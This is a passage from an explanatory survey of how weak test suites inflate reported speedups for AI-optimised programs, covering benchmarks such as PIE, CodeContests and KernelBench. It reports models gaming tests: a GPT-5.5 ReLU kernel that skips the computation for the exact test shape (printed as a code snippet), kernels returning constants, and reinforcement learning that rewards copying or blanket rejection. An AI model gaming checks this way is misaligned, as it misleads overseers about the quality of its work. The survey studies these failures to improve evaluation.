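| Mean speedup | 1.52 | 2.95 |

The conditioned model improved far more programs but also broke far more. The team suspected that always asking for a score of 10 leaves the model with too few options. To test this, they took six samples per program from the smaller CodeLlama 7B. With all six prompts asking for a 10, the model produced at least one correct rewrite for 59.95% of programs. Splitting the prompts evenly between scores of 8, 9 and 10 raised this to 64.36%.

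The drop in correctness counts only the errors that the tests caught, so it does not show whether accepted shortcuts became more common. They may well have, since a model that attempts more aggressive edits has more chances to make a wrong one that the tests miss. The hand inspection does not answer this question either, because all 120 programs came from the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which the team had not trained with performance conditioning.

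Ramasubramanian and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in 2026 when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by reinforcement learning. The reward was the speedup, or zero if a rewrite failed any test. Two standard training methods taught the model to copy the slow program, which passes the tests and earns a safe reward of 1. Their own method gives extra weight to rare, high rewards. It produced more failed rewrites but reached a mean speedup of 7.7 when they kept the best of 1,024 samples per program. Even if only one independent sample in a thousand is an accepted shortcut, there is a 64% chance that 1,024 samples include at least one.

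### How later work uses the same programs

Researchers who have reused PIE since 2025 have changed its programs, its tests or both. Kim and colleagues found that many of the 104 tests were exact or near duplicates. They cut the test set to 255 programs to balance the problems, and kept at most ten tests for each. On this version, OpenAI's o4-mini reached a mean speedup of 7.81 with their prompting method and five samples per program.

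Removing true duplicates loses nothing, but ten tests are still very few. A rewrite that fails on 1% of the test distribution has a 90% chance of passing ten independent tests. The filter may also have removed some useful tests, because it compared inputs by the short character sequences they share. By that measure, 100000 and 1000000 are nearly identical, but only the larger may lie beyond the end of a shortened array.

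Kim and colleagues' prompts could also encourage risky array sizes. One of their rules recommends fixed-size arrays in place of vectors that never grow or shrink. In their example, the program reads n at run time and then stores n values. A fixed array for those values needs a maximum size, which the code does not specify.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues kept 878 test programs but filtered the tests in a way that could hide an array that is too short. They first discarded programs that failed more than 5 tests or 5% of them, whichever was greater. They then removed every test that any remaining program failed. This removes faulty tests but can also remove good ones. If a source program has an array that is too short and fails only the two largest tests, the filter keeps the program and removes those tests, so a rewrite with the same fault would pass.

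*LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (2025), a follow-up to PIE, adds more rounds of selection. Anupam, Shypula and Bastani, two of whom also worked on PIE, generate eight rewrites of a program, keep the fastest one that passes the tests, and use it as the starting point for eight more. After four rounds, or 32 rewrites per program, their best mean speedup is 9.18, with the model DeepSeek 3.2. They acknowledge that passing tests does not guarantee equivalence. A shortcut accepted in the first round becomes part of the program that every later round tries to improve.

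*MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) limits some of these issues. It samples the slowest program for each of the 41 problems, then the second slowest, and so on, which prevents one problem from dominating. It uses 68 of these programs and reports medians and rankings, because a few very large speedups distort the mean. Its best median speedup was 1.74. A median also limits the effect of spurious speedups. If 8% of the results were spurious and all lay above the median, resetting them to 1.0 would lower the median only to the old 42nd percentile.

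Other groups have moved to different benchmarks. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Code Efficiency Optimization via Agent Skill Mining*, use 623 contest problems with 100 tests each. They choose among rewrites with 20 of the tests and score them with the other 80. This catches rewrites that passed the first 20 by luck. But the split is random, so if none of the 100 tests is large enough to expose an array that is too short, the held-out tests will miss it too.

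None of this later work appears to include a new count of shortened arrays. The closest to another manual inspection is in *SysLLMatic* (2025), which found one program with its core function removed among 145 that had passed the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. That 0.7% rate is much lower than 8.3%, but it covers a different shortcut on a different kind of program. Short exercises may contain few large tables to cut.

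Arrays that are too short are a familiar fault in code that no model has optimised. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) analyses wrong contest solutions to evaluate test suites, and at least three of its examples fail for this reason. One allocates 510,000 entries where the problem needs 1,000,010. Some of the programs given to models could therefore already contain the fault, and a rewrite that keeps the array size would inherit it without gaining any speed from it.

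A recount for PIE would be fairly easy, because Shypula and colleagues have published their models' outputs and results. A script could compare the array sizes in each source program and its rewrite, and an evaluator could run each rewrite that has a smaller array on the largest input its problem allows. That would show how many of the shortened arrays make a program wrong, and how much they added to the mean speedup.

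## How many wrong programs test suites accept

Shypula and colleagues called incomplete test suites an open problem when they reported the shortened arrays among their accepted rewrites. They cited AlphaCode, the program-writing system that supplied most of PIE's tests. AlphaCode's developers had read accepted programs and found that 30% to 62% of them were wrong, depending on the test suite. Researchers have since built much better suites for contest problems, but some wrong programs still pass them.

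Studies use "false positive rate" to mean either the share of wrong programs that a suite accepts or the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The second also depends on how many of the candidates are wrong. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 2% of the wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are correct, the suite accepts 10 wrong programs, about 2% of all those it accepts. If only 10 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts about 20 wrong programs, which are two thirds of the total accepted.

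### AlphaCode's audit of accepted programs

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured how many accepted programs were wrong in APPS and CodeContests, which are collections of contest-style problems, and HumanEval, which contains short exercises. For each test suite, they randomly picked 50 problems that one of their smaller models had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted solution per problem.

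| Test suite | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The rates are high partly because the model wrote so many programs. It made a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and 200 at each HumanEval problem. When almost all of a million attempts are wrong, even a suite that rarely accepts a wrong program will accept some of them.

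The final version of CodeContests adds generated tests and keeps only evaluation problems that have at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different correct outputs, so that a program cannot pass by always printing "YES". These changes cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. The 4% comes from two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

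Slow positives, the correct programs that pass the tests despite being too slow, were harder to remove than wrong programs. With the raw tests, 31 of the 50 programs were wrong, 13 were correct but too slow, and 6 were correct and fast enough. With the final tests, 2 were wrong, 21 were correct but too slow, and 27 were correct and fast enough. Among the correct programs, the share that were too slow fell only from 68% to 44%.

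The large number of slow positives suggests that the final suite still lacked large tests, which would also catch a program that makes an array too short. The 4% rate may therefore be too low for optimised code. It was measured on programs that a model wrote from scratch, and small tests can catch many of the errors in those. A rewrite chosen for its speed is more likely to have a fault that appears only on large inputs.

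### Why mutated tests rarely reach the largest input

The raw tests came from the contest site Codeforces, which displays a test in full only if it has at most about 400 characters. A list of 100,000 numbers takes at least 200,000 characters, so Li and colleagues could not collect tests of that size. They made new tests from the ones they had by randomly flipping bits in binary inputs, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or replacing characters in strings. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. For each problem, they stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time.

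Such changes leave an input at roughly its old length. Suppose a test consists of the number 5 followed by a list of five values. To turn it into a test with 100,000 values, a mutation would have to change the 5 and add 99,995 values, but none of the changes the team lists adds values. A program that stores the list in an array of 10,000 entries would probably never receive a list too long for it.

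Program B in the constructed example reads only one number, so the length limit matters less. If the contest's own tests included n = 1,000,000, Codeforces would show that test in full. But if the largest n in those tests was 5,000, small random changes to it would be unlikely to go past the end of B's table.

An input can also be invalid even when 30 solutions agree on its output. For example, if the contract promises a sorted list, 30 programs that use the same search method can give the same meaningless answer for an unsorted one. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests against the problems' stated constraints and found that only 67.1% were valid.

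AlphaCode's developers also trained a separate model to write test inputs, which they used to group candidate programs by behaviour. They warn that these inputs may be invalid. Shypula and colleagues describe PIE's extra tests as model-written, so the 4% rate does not necessarily apply to PIE.

### Faulty programs that contest sites accepted

Contest sites' own tests are usually better than the public substitutes, but they also miss faults. *Semi-Supervised Verified Feedback Generation* (Kaleeswaran, Santhiar and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,226 student submissions to four CodeChef problems. The tool grouped the submissions by solution method and used an automated logic solver to compare each one with a human-checked solution that used the same method.

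The tool found out-of-bounds array accesses in 99 submissions that had passed CodeChef's tests and been marked as correct. It reported faults in 265 such submissions altogether, including 112 that ran a loop too many times and 64 that initialised an array unnecessarily.

Not all of these faults would lead to a wrong answer. An unnecessary initialisation may be harmless, and so may a read outside an array, as with program B at n = 10,007. One published example looks for the path with the largest sum through a triangle of numbers. For the first entry in each row, the program also reads a left neighbour that does not exist. From the third row on, the memory at that position usually belongs to the unused end of an earlier row. If the leftover value there is small enough, it does not affect the answer.

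The tool also flagged that program's fixed array size of 101 by 101, because the checked solution sets its array sizes from n. It compared the two programs without using the contest's limit, so it would also flag an array that was just large enough. The number of accepted submissions that fail on a permitted input could therefore be lower than 99.

More direct evidence comes from sites where users can try to break each other's accepted programs with new inputs, which contestants call hacking. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,046 programs from one such site, the Universal Online Judge. All had passed the site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them.

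### Using programs to write the tests

A language model cannot reliably write out a list of a million numbers, because the list is longer than the text it can produce. Most of the recent methods therefore ask the model for a generator, a short program that prints the input. They also ask for a validator, a program that checks whether an input satisfies the contract.

For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had a model write a test input generator for each problem and about 20 commands for running it. The commands produce inputs from small to large, including random data, edge cases and inputs designed around likely mistakes. When the validator rejected an input, the model received the reason and revised the generator. A known correct solution supplied the expected outputs.

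The team tried the new tests on 1.72 million contest submissions with known verdicts. They counted the problems where a suite accepted at least 90% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. Almost twice as many problems met that standard with the largest version of CodeContests+ as with the original CodeContests tests, although the number of tests per problem was about the same. A version with only 25 tests per problem improved on the original by more than 80%.

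*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds the HardTests dataset from several types of test input. A language model writes some small inputs directly and produces larger random ones with a generator. For problems with only a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", it writes a separate generator for each answer. It also describes plausible solutions that would be wrong or too slow, then writes generators for inputs that should make them fail. A validator removes invalid inputs. Up to eight human-written solutions compute the outputs, and two of them must agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

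The team used the suite to judge programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, and counted programs that were too slow as wrong. With only the directly written inputs, 58% of the accepted programs were wrong. Adding the random inputs and those sorted by answer lowered this to 35%. Adding the inputs aimed at plausible faults lowered it to 21%, though it was still 44% on the hardest problems.

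The same complete HardTests suite did much better on programs by GPT-4o. Of the programs it accepted, 7% were wrong, or 18% on the hardest problems. A stronger model submits fewer wrong programs, so the suite accepts fewer. Of the human programs it accepted, 21% were wrong, slightly worse than the 19% for TACO, an older dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. But TACO's tests rejected 19% of the correct human programs, while HardTests rejected only 7%.

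*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines exhaustive sets of small inputs, large random or extreme inputs, and worst-case inputs for slow algorithms. The extreme inputs are meant to trigger integer overflows and out-of-bounds array accesses, so they are the most relevant to shortened arrays. To get a reliable input validator, the model writes three, and the method keeps the one that best classifies 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break the rules.

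On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with 33 model-written programs for each, AutoCode's tests accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs. Leaving out any one type of input raised this to at most 1.7%, and leaving out the random and extreme inputs raised it to 1.6%. Most wrong programs in this sample evidently failed more than one type of test. A program with a shortened array may fail only on the extreme inputs, so catching wrong programs among speed-optimised rewrites could depend much more on those inputs.

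*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) goes further in ensuring that test inputs are valid. Each of its 1,006 problems has a formally written contract, and a proof checker confirms that each generator can produce only valid inputs. Some generators sample at random, and others target likely faults with the smallest and largest sizes, boundary values and many duplicates. The guarantee depends on the contract being correct, and reviewers had to correct 14 statements of which inputs are permitted.

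The test suites in VeriContest average 246 tests per problem and run 99.60% of the lines in the reference solutions. This figure, called line coverage, doesn't measure the share of wrong programs that the tests reject, and it is weak evidence of whether they would catch a shortcut. For example, a single run of program B with n = 10 executes every line of B.

### Tests aimed at one program

The designers of a test suite have to anticipate faults in programs they have not seen. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a model the source code of a particular wrong program and asks it for an input that breaks the program. The model can run the program on small trial inputs and calculate how much work the program would do in the worst case. It then writes code to generate the attack input. Separate components try inputs near the allowed limits and look for collisions in hash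 functions, which some programs use to compare long strings quickly.

Before the attacks, the model tests its own validators with invalid inputs that look valid and valid inputs that look invalid, and repairs any validator that misclassifies them. People had to intervene in fewer than 5% of cases. During an attack, a standard solution supplies the correct output, so the model only has to find the input. Expert programmers inspected 600 of the successful inputs and found them all valid.

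Shi and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 to search for inputs that would expose errors in programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests but failed the official ones. It found such inputs for 65% of the programs, but for only 24% with its reasoning mode switched off. The team added the successful inputs to CodeContests+ and named the result CodeContests++. The share of wrong programs that passed fell from about 15% to 4%. That share might be higher for new programs, because the team appears to have measured it on the same collection of submissions it had used to find the inputs.

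The next table compares these results with those of Zhou and colleagues, who compared five test suites on 7,538 problems with about 196,000 human submissions. Shi and colleagues used 1,000 problems, each with a single correct output, and removed invalid tests first.

| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted (Zhou and colleagues) | Correct programs rejected (Zhou and colleagues) | Wrong programs accepted, invalid tests removed (Shi and colleagues) |
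|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | – |
| CodeContests++ | – | – | 3.7% |

CodeContests has a low false-positive rate in the first column of results, but it also rejects almost half of the correct programs. An invalid test can fail correct and wrong programs alike, so it lowers the false-positive rate without distinguishing between them. Without the invalid tests, nearly a quarter of the wrong programs passed. The two studies used different problems and submissions, which must explain some of the difference between their rates. The rate for HardTests also rose, although fewer than 3% of its tests were invalid.

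Stronger tests changed the scores of recent models only slightly. The share of problems that DeepSeek V3.2 solved on the first attempt fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its accepted solutions had been wrong. The score of the weaker Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its accepted solutions had been wrong. Even these small corrections reversed the ranking of GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, whose scores had been 0.2 percentage points apart.

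### A judge that has to show the failing input

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues presented ARBITER, a model trained to judge whether a program is correct. It receives the problem statement and source code and can run its own tests, but has no access to the official tests or a reference solution. If it rejects the program, it must also supply code that generates an input on which the program fails. Separate software then checks that the input is valid and compares the program's output with that of a reference solution.

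The evaluation of ARBITER used 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). Two thirds of the programs had failed the official tests. Experienced contestants wrote a validator for each problem, because USACO publishes its tests and solutions but no validators. ARBITER broke 97% of the wrong programs on the easier problems and 79% on the harder ones. It also broke 51% of the 1,046 programs that had passed the Universal Online Judge's standard tests. GPT-5.5, which is much more expensive to run, broke 77% of them without tools.

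Deng and colleagues also report two cases in which ARBITER found a valid input that broke a program the official tests had accepted. Such an input proves that the program is wrong. A program can still be wrong when ARBITER finds no such input, as was the case for about one in six of the programs it accepted on the harder USACO problems.

Most of the model's counterexamples were short. Depending on the benchmark, 66% to 89% of its valid inputs were smaller than a kilobyte, and 7% to 24% were at least a megabyte. A short input can still contain a very large number, so we cannot infer from these sizes how often the model tested the limits of a contract. Training increased the share of inputs of at least a megabyte on every benchmark.

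### Why the problem remains open

Running large test suites takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues needed more than 300 million program runs for their evaluation, on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. They suggest using fewer tests during training to save time. But a model produces the most programs during training, so rare false positives have the most chances to appear then.

Every test also needs to be valid. If a rewrite trims an oversized array to the contract's limit of 1,000,000 entries, a test with 1,000,001 values would make this correct program fail. Wang and colleagues can detect many errors in a validator by running it on the sample inputs from the problem statement, but they have no automatic way to detect a missing constraint. Shi and colleagues' stricter validators rejected 0.34% of the tests in CodeContests+, all of which had passed the original validators. Professional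 problem setters make such mistakes too, and one problem in the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest had an incorrect test.

Expected outputs are easier to get in program optimisation, because the reference program can supply them if it is correct and fast enough on the new input. But some problems have several right answers, and a plain comparison of outputs would reject a correct rewrite that prints a different one. In HardTests, 25.4% of problems need a special program to compare outputs.

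The hardest problem is that the right test depends on the program. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program that walks each path separately is quick on randomly generated trees because their paths are short. With 100,000 nodes, it takes on the order of a million steps on a random tree, but about five billion if the nodes form a single chain. A million random trees of that size would probably not include a chain.

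The largest permitted input should expose a shortened array, but a contract can have several limits, and a test that reaches one may not reach the others. Suppose a problem allows up to 100 parcels with weights of up to 1,000 each, and the reference program uses an array with one entry for every possible total weight, which takes 100,001 entries. If a rewrite has only 10,001, a test with 100 parcels of weight 50 reaches the limit on the number of parcels but a total of only 5,000, so the rewrite passes. The evaluator needs a test with many heavy parcels, and has to look at how the program uses the array to know that.

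### What better tests do for training

Test suites also determine the reward when models are trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same problems, once with the original CodeContests tests and once with their own. The model received +1 for a program that passed every test and −1 otherwise. They measured how many problems each version solved on the first attempt in LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems.

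| Difficulty in LiveCodeBench | Trained with CodeContests tests | Trained with CodeContests+ tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The better tests helped at every level, but the gains were small and may have little to do with false positives. The original suite's most obvious fault was rejecting correct programs. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang and colleagues checked, the suite accepted at most a tenth of the correct submissions. A model in training would rarely earn a reward on such a problem, even for correct programs.

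He et al. ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, and about 5,000 problems. They tested it on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench. Before training, it solved 38.5% on the first attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with HardTests raised it to 39.4%. The difference was clearer with ten attempts per problem. The model then solved 59 problems before training, 60 after training with TACO and 68 after training with HardTests. TACO's tests reject more correct programs than HardTests does, and accept more wrong ones from most models, so this experiment does not separate the effects of the two errors either.

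In a trial run while training ARBITER, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for giving the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could do well by rejecting almost everything. Its tool use fell from about five uses per program to less than one, and its accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final version, the model receives a reward of only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program and a further 0.75 for giving an input that breaks it.

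Wang and colleagues rewarded only correctness, as did He and colleagues, so a wrong program that passed the tests received the same reward as a correct one. When the reward also includes speed, as in Chambon and colleagues' study, a wrong program that skips some of the computation can receive a higher reward than a correct one.

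## What happens to reported speedups when the tests are strengthened

Several teams have rescored optimised programs with better tests, a fairer reference program, or both. The reported speedups fell for GPU kernels but rose for short Python functions and contest programs. They rose because the old tests had been too small to reveal real gains.

### Harder tests and a faster baseline

KernelBench is a 2025 benchmark in which a model replaces operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with faster GPU kernels. Of its 250 problems, 100 involve a single operation, such as ReLU or a matrix multiplication, 100 involve a chain of operations, and 50 involve a complete neural network. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published KernelBench-Verified, which keeps the same problems but evaluates solutions more strictly.

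The team excluded three of the chains because their correct output is always zero. One of these replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero. GPT-5.5's kernel for that chain only returned zeros, which gave a speedup of 235×. No test could reject the kernel, because its output is correct for every input.

In May 2026 the team tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and the team kept the fastest correct one.

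The original KernelBench draws its test inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues kept that test and added three more, which multiply the same inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel must pass all four tests to count as correct. They timed the kernels only on the original inputs, so the new tests change which kernels count as correct but not each kernel's measured speed.

They also changed the baseline. KernelBench had timed PyTorch at full 32-bit precision. Recent Nvidia GPUs have Tensor Cores, units that multiply matrices much faster when allowed to round the numbers to a shorter format called TF32. One line of code switches this on, and neural networks lose almost no accuracy. If the baseline leaves it off, a kernel that merely switches it on looks like a large improvement. Switching it on made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

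With both changes, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. It was still the best of the seven models, and none reached 1 on any of the three groups of problems. But the result depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the chains.

### How much of the fall comes from wrong kernels

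Most of the fall in GPT-5.5's mean speedup comes from the new baseline. On the chains, the new baseline alone cut the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests alone cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Weighting these figures by the number of problems suggests that the hidden tests alone would have lowered the overall speedup only from 1.43 to about 1.3.

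Zhang and colleagues also counted how many problems each change affected.

| Affected by | Single operations | Chains | Complete networks | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New baseline only | 16 | 32 | 5 | 53 (21.2%) |
| Hidden tests only | 26 | 2 | 1 | 29 (11.6%) |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 (2.4%) |
| Neither | 58 | 61 | 43 | 162 (64.8%) |

These percentages are shares of problems, not error rates for kernels. A problem counts as affected by the hidden tests if at least one of the seven models had a kernel that passed the old test and failed a new one. It counts as affected by the baseline if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more.

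A single shortcut can still raise the score noticeably. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel had a reported speedup of 374×. In a geometric mean over 100 single operations, that kernel raises the result by about 6% (the hundredth root of 374 is 1.06) compared with one that only matches PyTorch. This increase is more than a third of the fall from 1.37 to 1.17. In an ordinary mean, the kernel would have added 3.73.

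After the hidden tests removed the fast but incorrect kernels, GPT-5.5 still had a correct kernel for 99 of the 100 single operations. The score therefore fell mostly because slower, correct kernels replaced the ones removed.

Stricter checking can also raise the reported speedup. Tightening the permitted numerical error from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised GPT-5.5's mean speedup on single operations from 0.90 to 1.25, while its share of solved problems fell from 99% to 83%. Many of the rejected kernels add up very long lists of numbers, so their rounding error approaches the stricter limit even when the program is sound. These kernels also tended to be slow, and because the mean covers only solved problems, rejecting them made the model look faster.

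### Why the ReLU shortcut needs new values and not new shapes

The KernelBench prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs. For ReLU, that code produces an array of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. In simplified form, GPT-5.5's answer was:

```python
if x.size(0) == 4096 and x.size(1) == 393216:
    return x                    # no ReLU at all
return fast_relu_cuda(x)        # a correct kernel
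```

If an evaluator tests arrays of other shapes, even ones with negative numbers, the program passes because it sends them all to the correct kernel on the last line. The fault appears only when an array of the original shape contains a negative number. Multiplying the original inputs by −1 produces about 1.6 billion negative numbers, and the program returns each one unchanged instead of returning zero.

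A shortened array needs the opposite treatment, a longer list instead of new values.

Negation caught the most failures of the four new tests, and the other three caught subtler ones. One GPT-5.5 kernel rescales a set of numbers by their variance, which it computes as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This takes one pass over the data, while the safer method takes two, but the subtraction leaves mostly rounding error when the two terms are large and nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and 0.236 on inputs three times as large. Zhang and colleagues report that leading models consistently use this formula, so it looks more like a common programming mistake than an exploit.

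Some of the speedups were real. One kernel computes GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, in a single pass, where PyTorch launched seven separate kernels. It passed all four tests and was 8.5 times as fast as the PyTorch version.

### Fixed shapes and the input contract

Zhang and colleagues did not vary the shapes because they regard code written for one array size as ordinary engineering. One GPT-5.5 kernel is written for a network with 64 channels and is 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, partly because the compiler can write out all 64 steps of its loop in advance. The team argues that testing it at other sizes would measure its robustness to new shapes instead of the quality of the optimisation.

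Like the kernel whose loop stops at 128 terms, this one is legitimate only because KernelBench fixes the size. It ignores any channel beyond the 64th, so if the contract also allowed 128 channels, the same line would be a shortcut that the tests would not detect.

A shape check would make the kernel safe under either contract by choosing the fast loop for up to 64 channels and PyTorch's own code for anything larger. The check would add almost no overhead. The ReLU program also checked the shape, but used the result to decide when to skip the work.

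No test in KernelBench-Verified uses a size larger than the one the model saw. That is reasonable for ranking kernel writers, but it means the benchmark cannot measure how often models shorten arrays or loops.

### What the hidden tests missed

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 check for remaining shortcuts in the 453 kernels that had passed every test and beaten the new baseline. Both models flagged the same six kernels. Human reviewers cleared two that had fixed loop lengths and confirmed the other four (0.9% of the 453) as hacks.

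That rate is probably too low. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34 kernels, mostly for differences in edge cases such as invalid numbers. Claude alone flagged eight, which the team says simplify the algebra incorrectly but happen to stay within the permitted error. Those eight are wrong even though only one judge flagged them, and adding them gives 12 of 453, or 2.6%.

The confirmed hacks include the running-product kernel that stops at zero and a kernel by Kimi K2.6 with a speedup of 8.3×. The Kimi kernel averages a prediction error over a table of 32,768 by 32,768 entries, but compares each entry with the target for its row instead of its column. Because the test data are random and there are about a billion entries, the average comes out almost the same either way, even if all the inputs are rescaled. A test with predictions that tend to match their targets would expose the fault. The speedup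 may not be spurious, though, because looking up the right target would probably take about as long.

The last two hacks produced speedups of only 1.1 and 1.02. For all four problems, the team removed the test inputs and sizes from the prompt and asked for new kernels, and the shortcuts disappeared. This suggests that models exploit what they can see of the tests. But four problems are very weak evidence, and a second attempt with the old prompt might also have avoided the shortcuts.

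Even with well-chosen inputs, a test can accept a wrong program if it compares outputs too loosely. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two kernels for softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into positive fractions adding up to 1. In the KernelBench problem, each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025. For 16-bit numbers, KernelBench permits an error of 0.01, which is 4,000 times the average output. The two kernels passed without computing softmax, although they did not come from training or search aimed at speed.

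New input values would hardly help here, because the outputs always add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues' error limit of 0.001 for 32-bit numbers is 400 times the average output, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass all four of their tests. To reject such a kernel, an evaluator has to measure the error relative to the size of the correct answer.

### Two earlier corrections to KernelBench

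Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, estimated that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They studied kernels from a system built by Sakana AI. For each single-operation task, they sampled three kernels, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write tests that would expose them, and checked those tests by hand. They then ran the tests on all the system's kernels.

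The 31 points are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures. Zhu and colleagues objected that KernelBench never varied array shapes or memory layouts, so they may have rejected some kernels that Zhang and colleagues would accept. They also measured correctness but not how much speed the wrong kernels had gained.

Two examples show how a task can make testing useless. One computes ReLU of x − 2. The answer is zero for any x between 0 and 1, so a kernel that always returns zero passes tests that use only those inputs, although it is wrong for x = 3. The other takes the mean of a softmax. The outputs of a softmax over n numbers sum to 1, so their mean is always 1/n, and a kernel that returns this constant is correct.

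They also point to a flaw in KernelBench's tests, which computed the reference answer first and left it in the GPU's memory. A kernel that read outside its own array could read that answer and return exactly the right output.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, removed suspect tasks instead of adding tests. Their optimisation system had an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 when the suspect tasks were removed. They dropped a task if its outputs were all close to zero, barely changed with the input, or were nearly uniform across the array. They also dropped it if a language model judged the PyTorch baseline to be inefficient. They list nearly 90 dropped tasks, and for roughly 60 of these they give the inefficient baseline as the only reason.

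Both kernels that the team prints as examples of what it calls fake speedups appear to give correct results. In one task, the PyTorch program multiplies by a diagonal matrix as if it were a full one. The kernel uses a better algorithm, multiplying each row by a single number, and is 51 times as fast. The other task takes a softmax over a single number, which always gives 1, then applies tanh and multiplies by a fixed factor. The kernel writes out the resulting constant directly and is 124 times as fast. Its source code still contains all the loops for the earlier steps, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. A reader who skimmed the code could easily think that the kernel did the full computation.

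Those two kernels alone contribute 0.87 to an ordinary mean over 200 tasks. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 is therefore good evidence that badly designed tasks inflate averages, but it does not measure how much of the speedup came from wrong programs.

Lange and colleagues then built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which checks each kernel with several starting states and input shapes. They also timed kernels on shapes not used during optimisation. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage on these new shapes, so their gains had depended partly on the input. A kernel for a larger block of a neural network kept its advantage.

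### Real gains that small tests hide

Le and colleagues looked for the opposite error in 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks of short Python functions: EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task includes an ordinary solution and another that the benchmark presents as faster. They ran both 30 times on the supplied tests and used a statistical test to separate real differences from timing noise. Only 94 of the 1,538 supposedly faster solutions (6.11%) were measurably faster. The total includes solutions that failed a test or timed out.

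Two of the researchers then read 308 of the remaining pairs. In 209 they found a change that should plausibly save time, such as a better algorithm or data structure. In 84 the changes were superficial, such as new variable names. In the other 15, the "faster" solution was identical to the ordinary one.

One of the hidden gains is in a function that checks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, while the faster one goes through pairs and stores the third number that would bring each pair's sum to zero. The longest list in the supplied tests has six numbers. If no three of them add up to zero, the ordinary solution tries 20 groups and the faster one takes 14 steps. With 1,000 numbers, the counts would be about 166 million and 500,000.

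To expose such gains, Le and colleagues had language models write ten demanding tests per task. One agent writes the tests, a second works out why any of them fail on the ordinary solution, and a third repairs them. Of the tasks that had shown no measurable gain, the team left out 99 whose pairs had no meaningful change and applied the method to the other 1,345. Tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed a gain in 323 of these tasks (24.01%), and tests by GPT-4o in 342 (25.43%). Tests from COFFE, an earlier generator, revealed a gain in at most 2%.

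Even the new tests confirmed fewer than half of the 209 changes that the researchers had judged plausible. Some tests called a helper function that existed only in the ordinary solution, so they could not run on the faster one. Other changes may have produced gains too small to detect, or no gain at all.

The new tests revealed many more speedups in code written by models. With the supplied tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's code was measurably faster than the ordinary solution on 150 of the 1,538 tasks. With the new tests, it was faster on 680 or 698, depending on which model wrote the tests. The counts for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also rose, and the order of the three models stayed the same.

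### Inputs built to make a program slow

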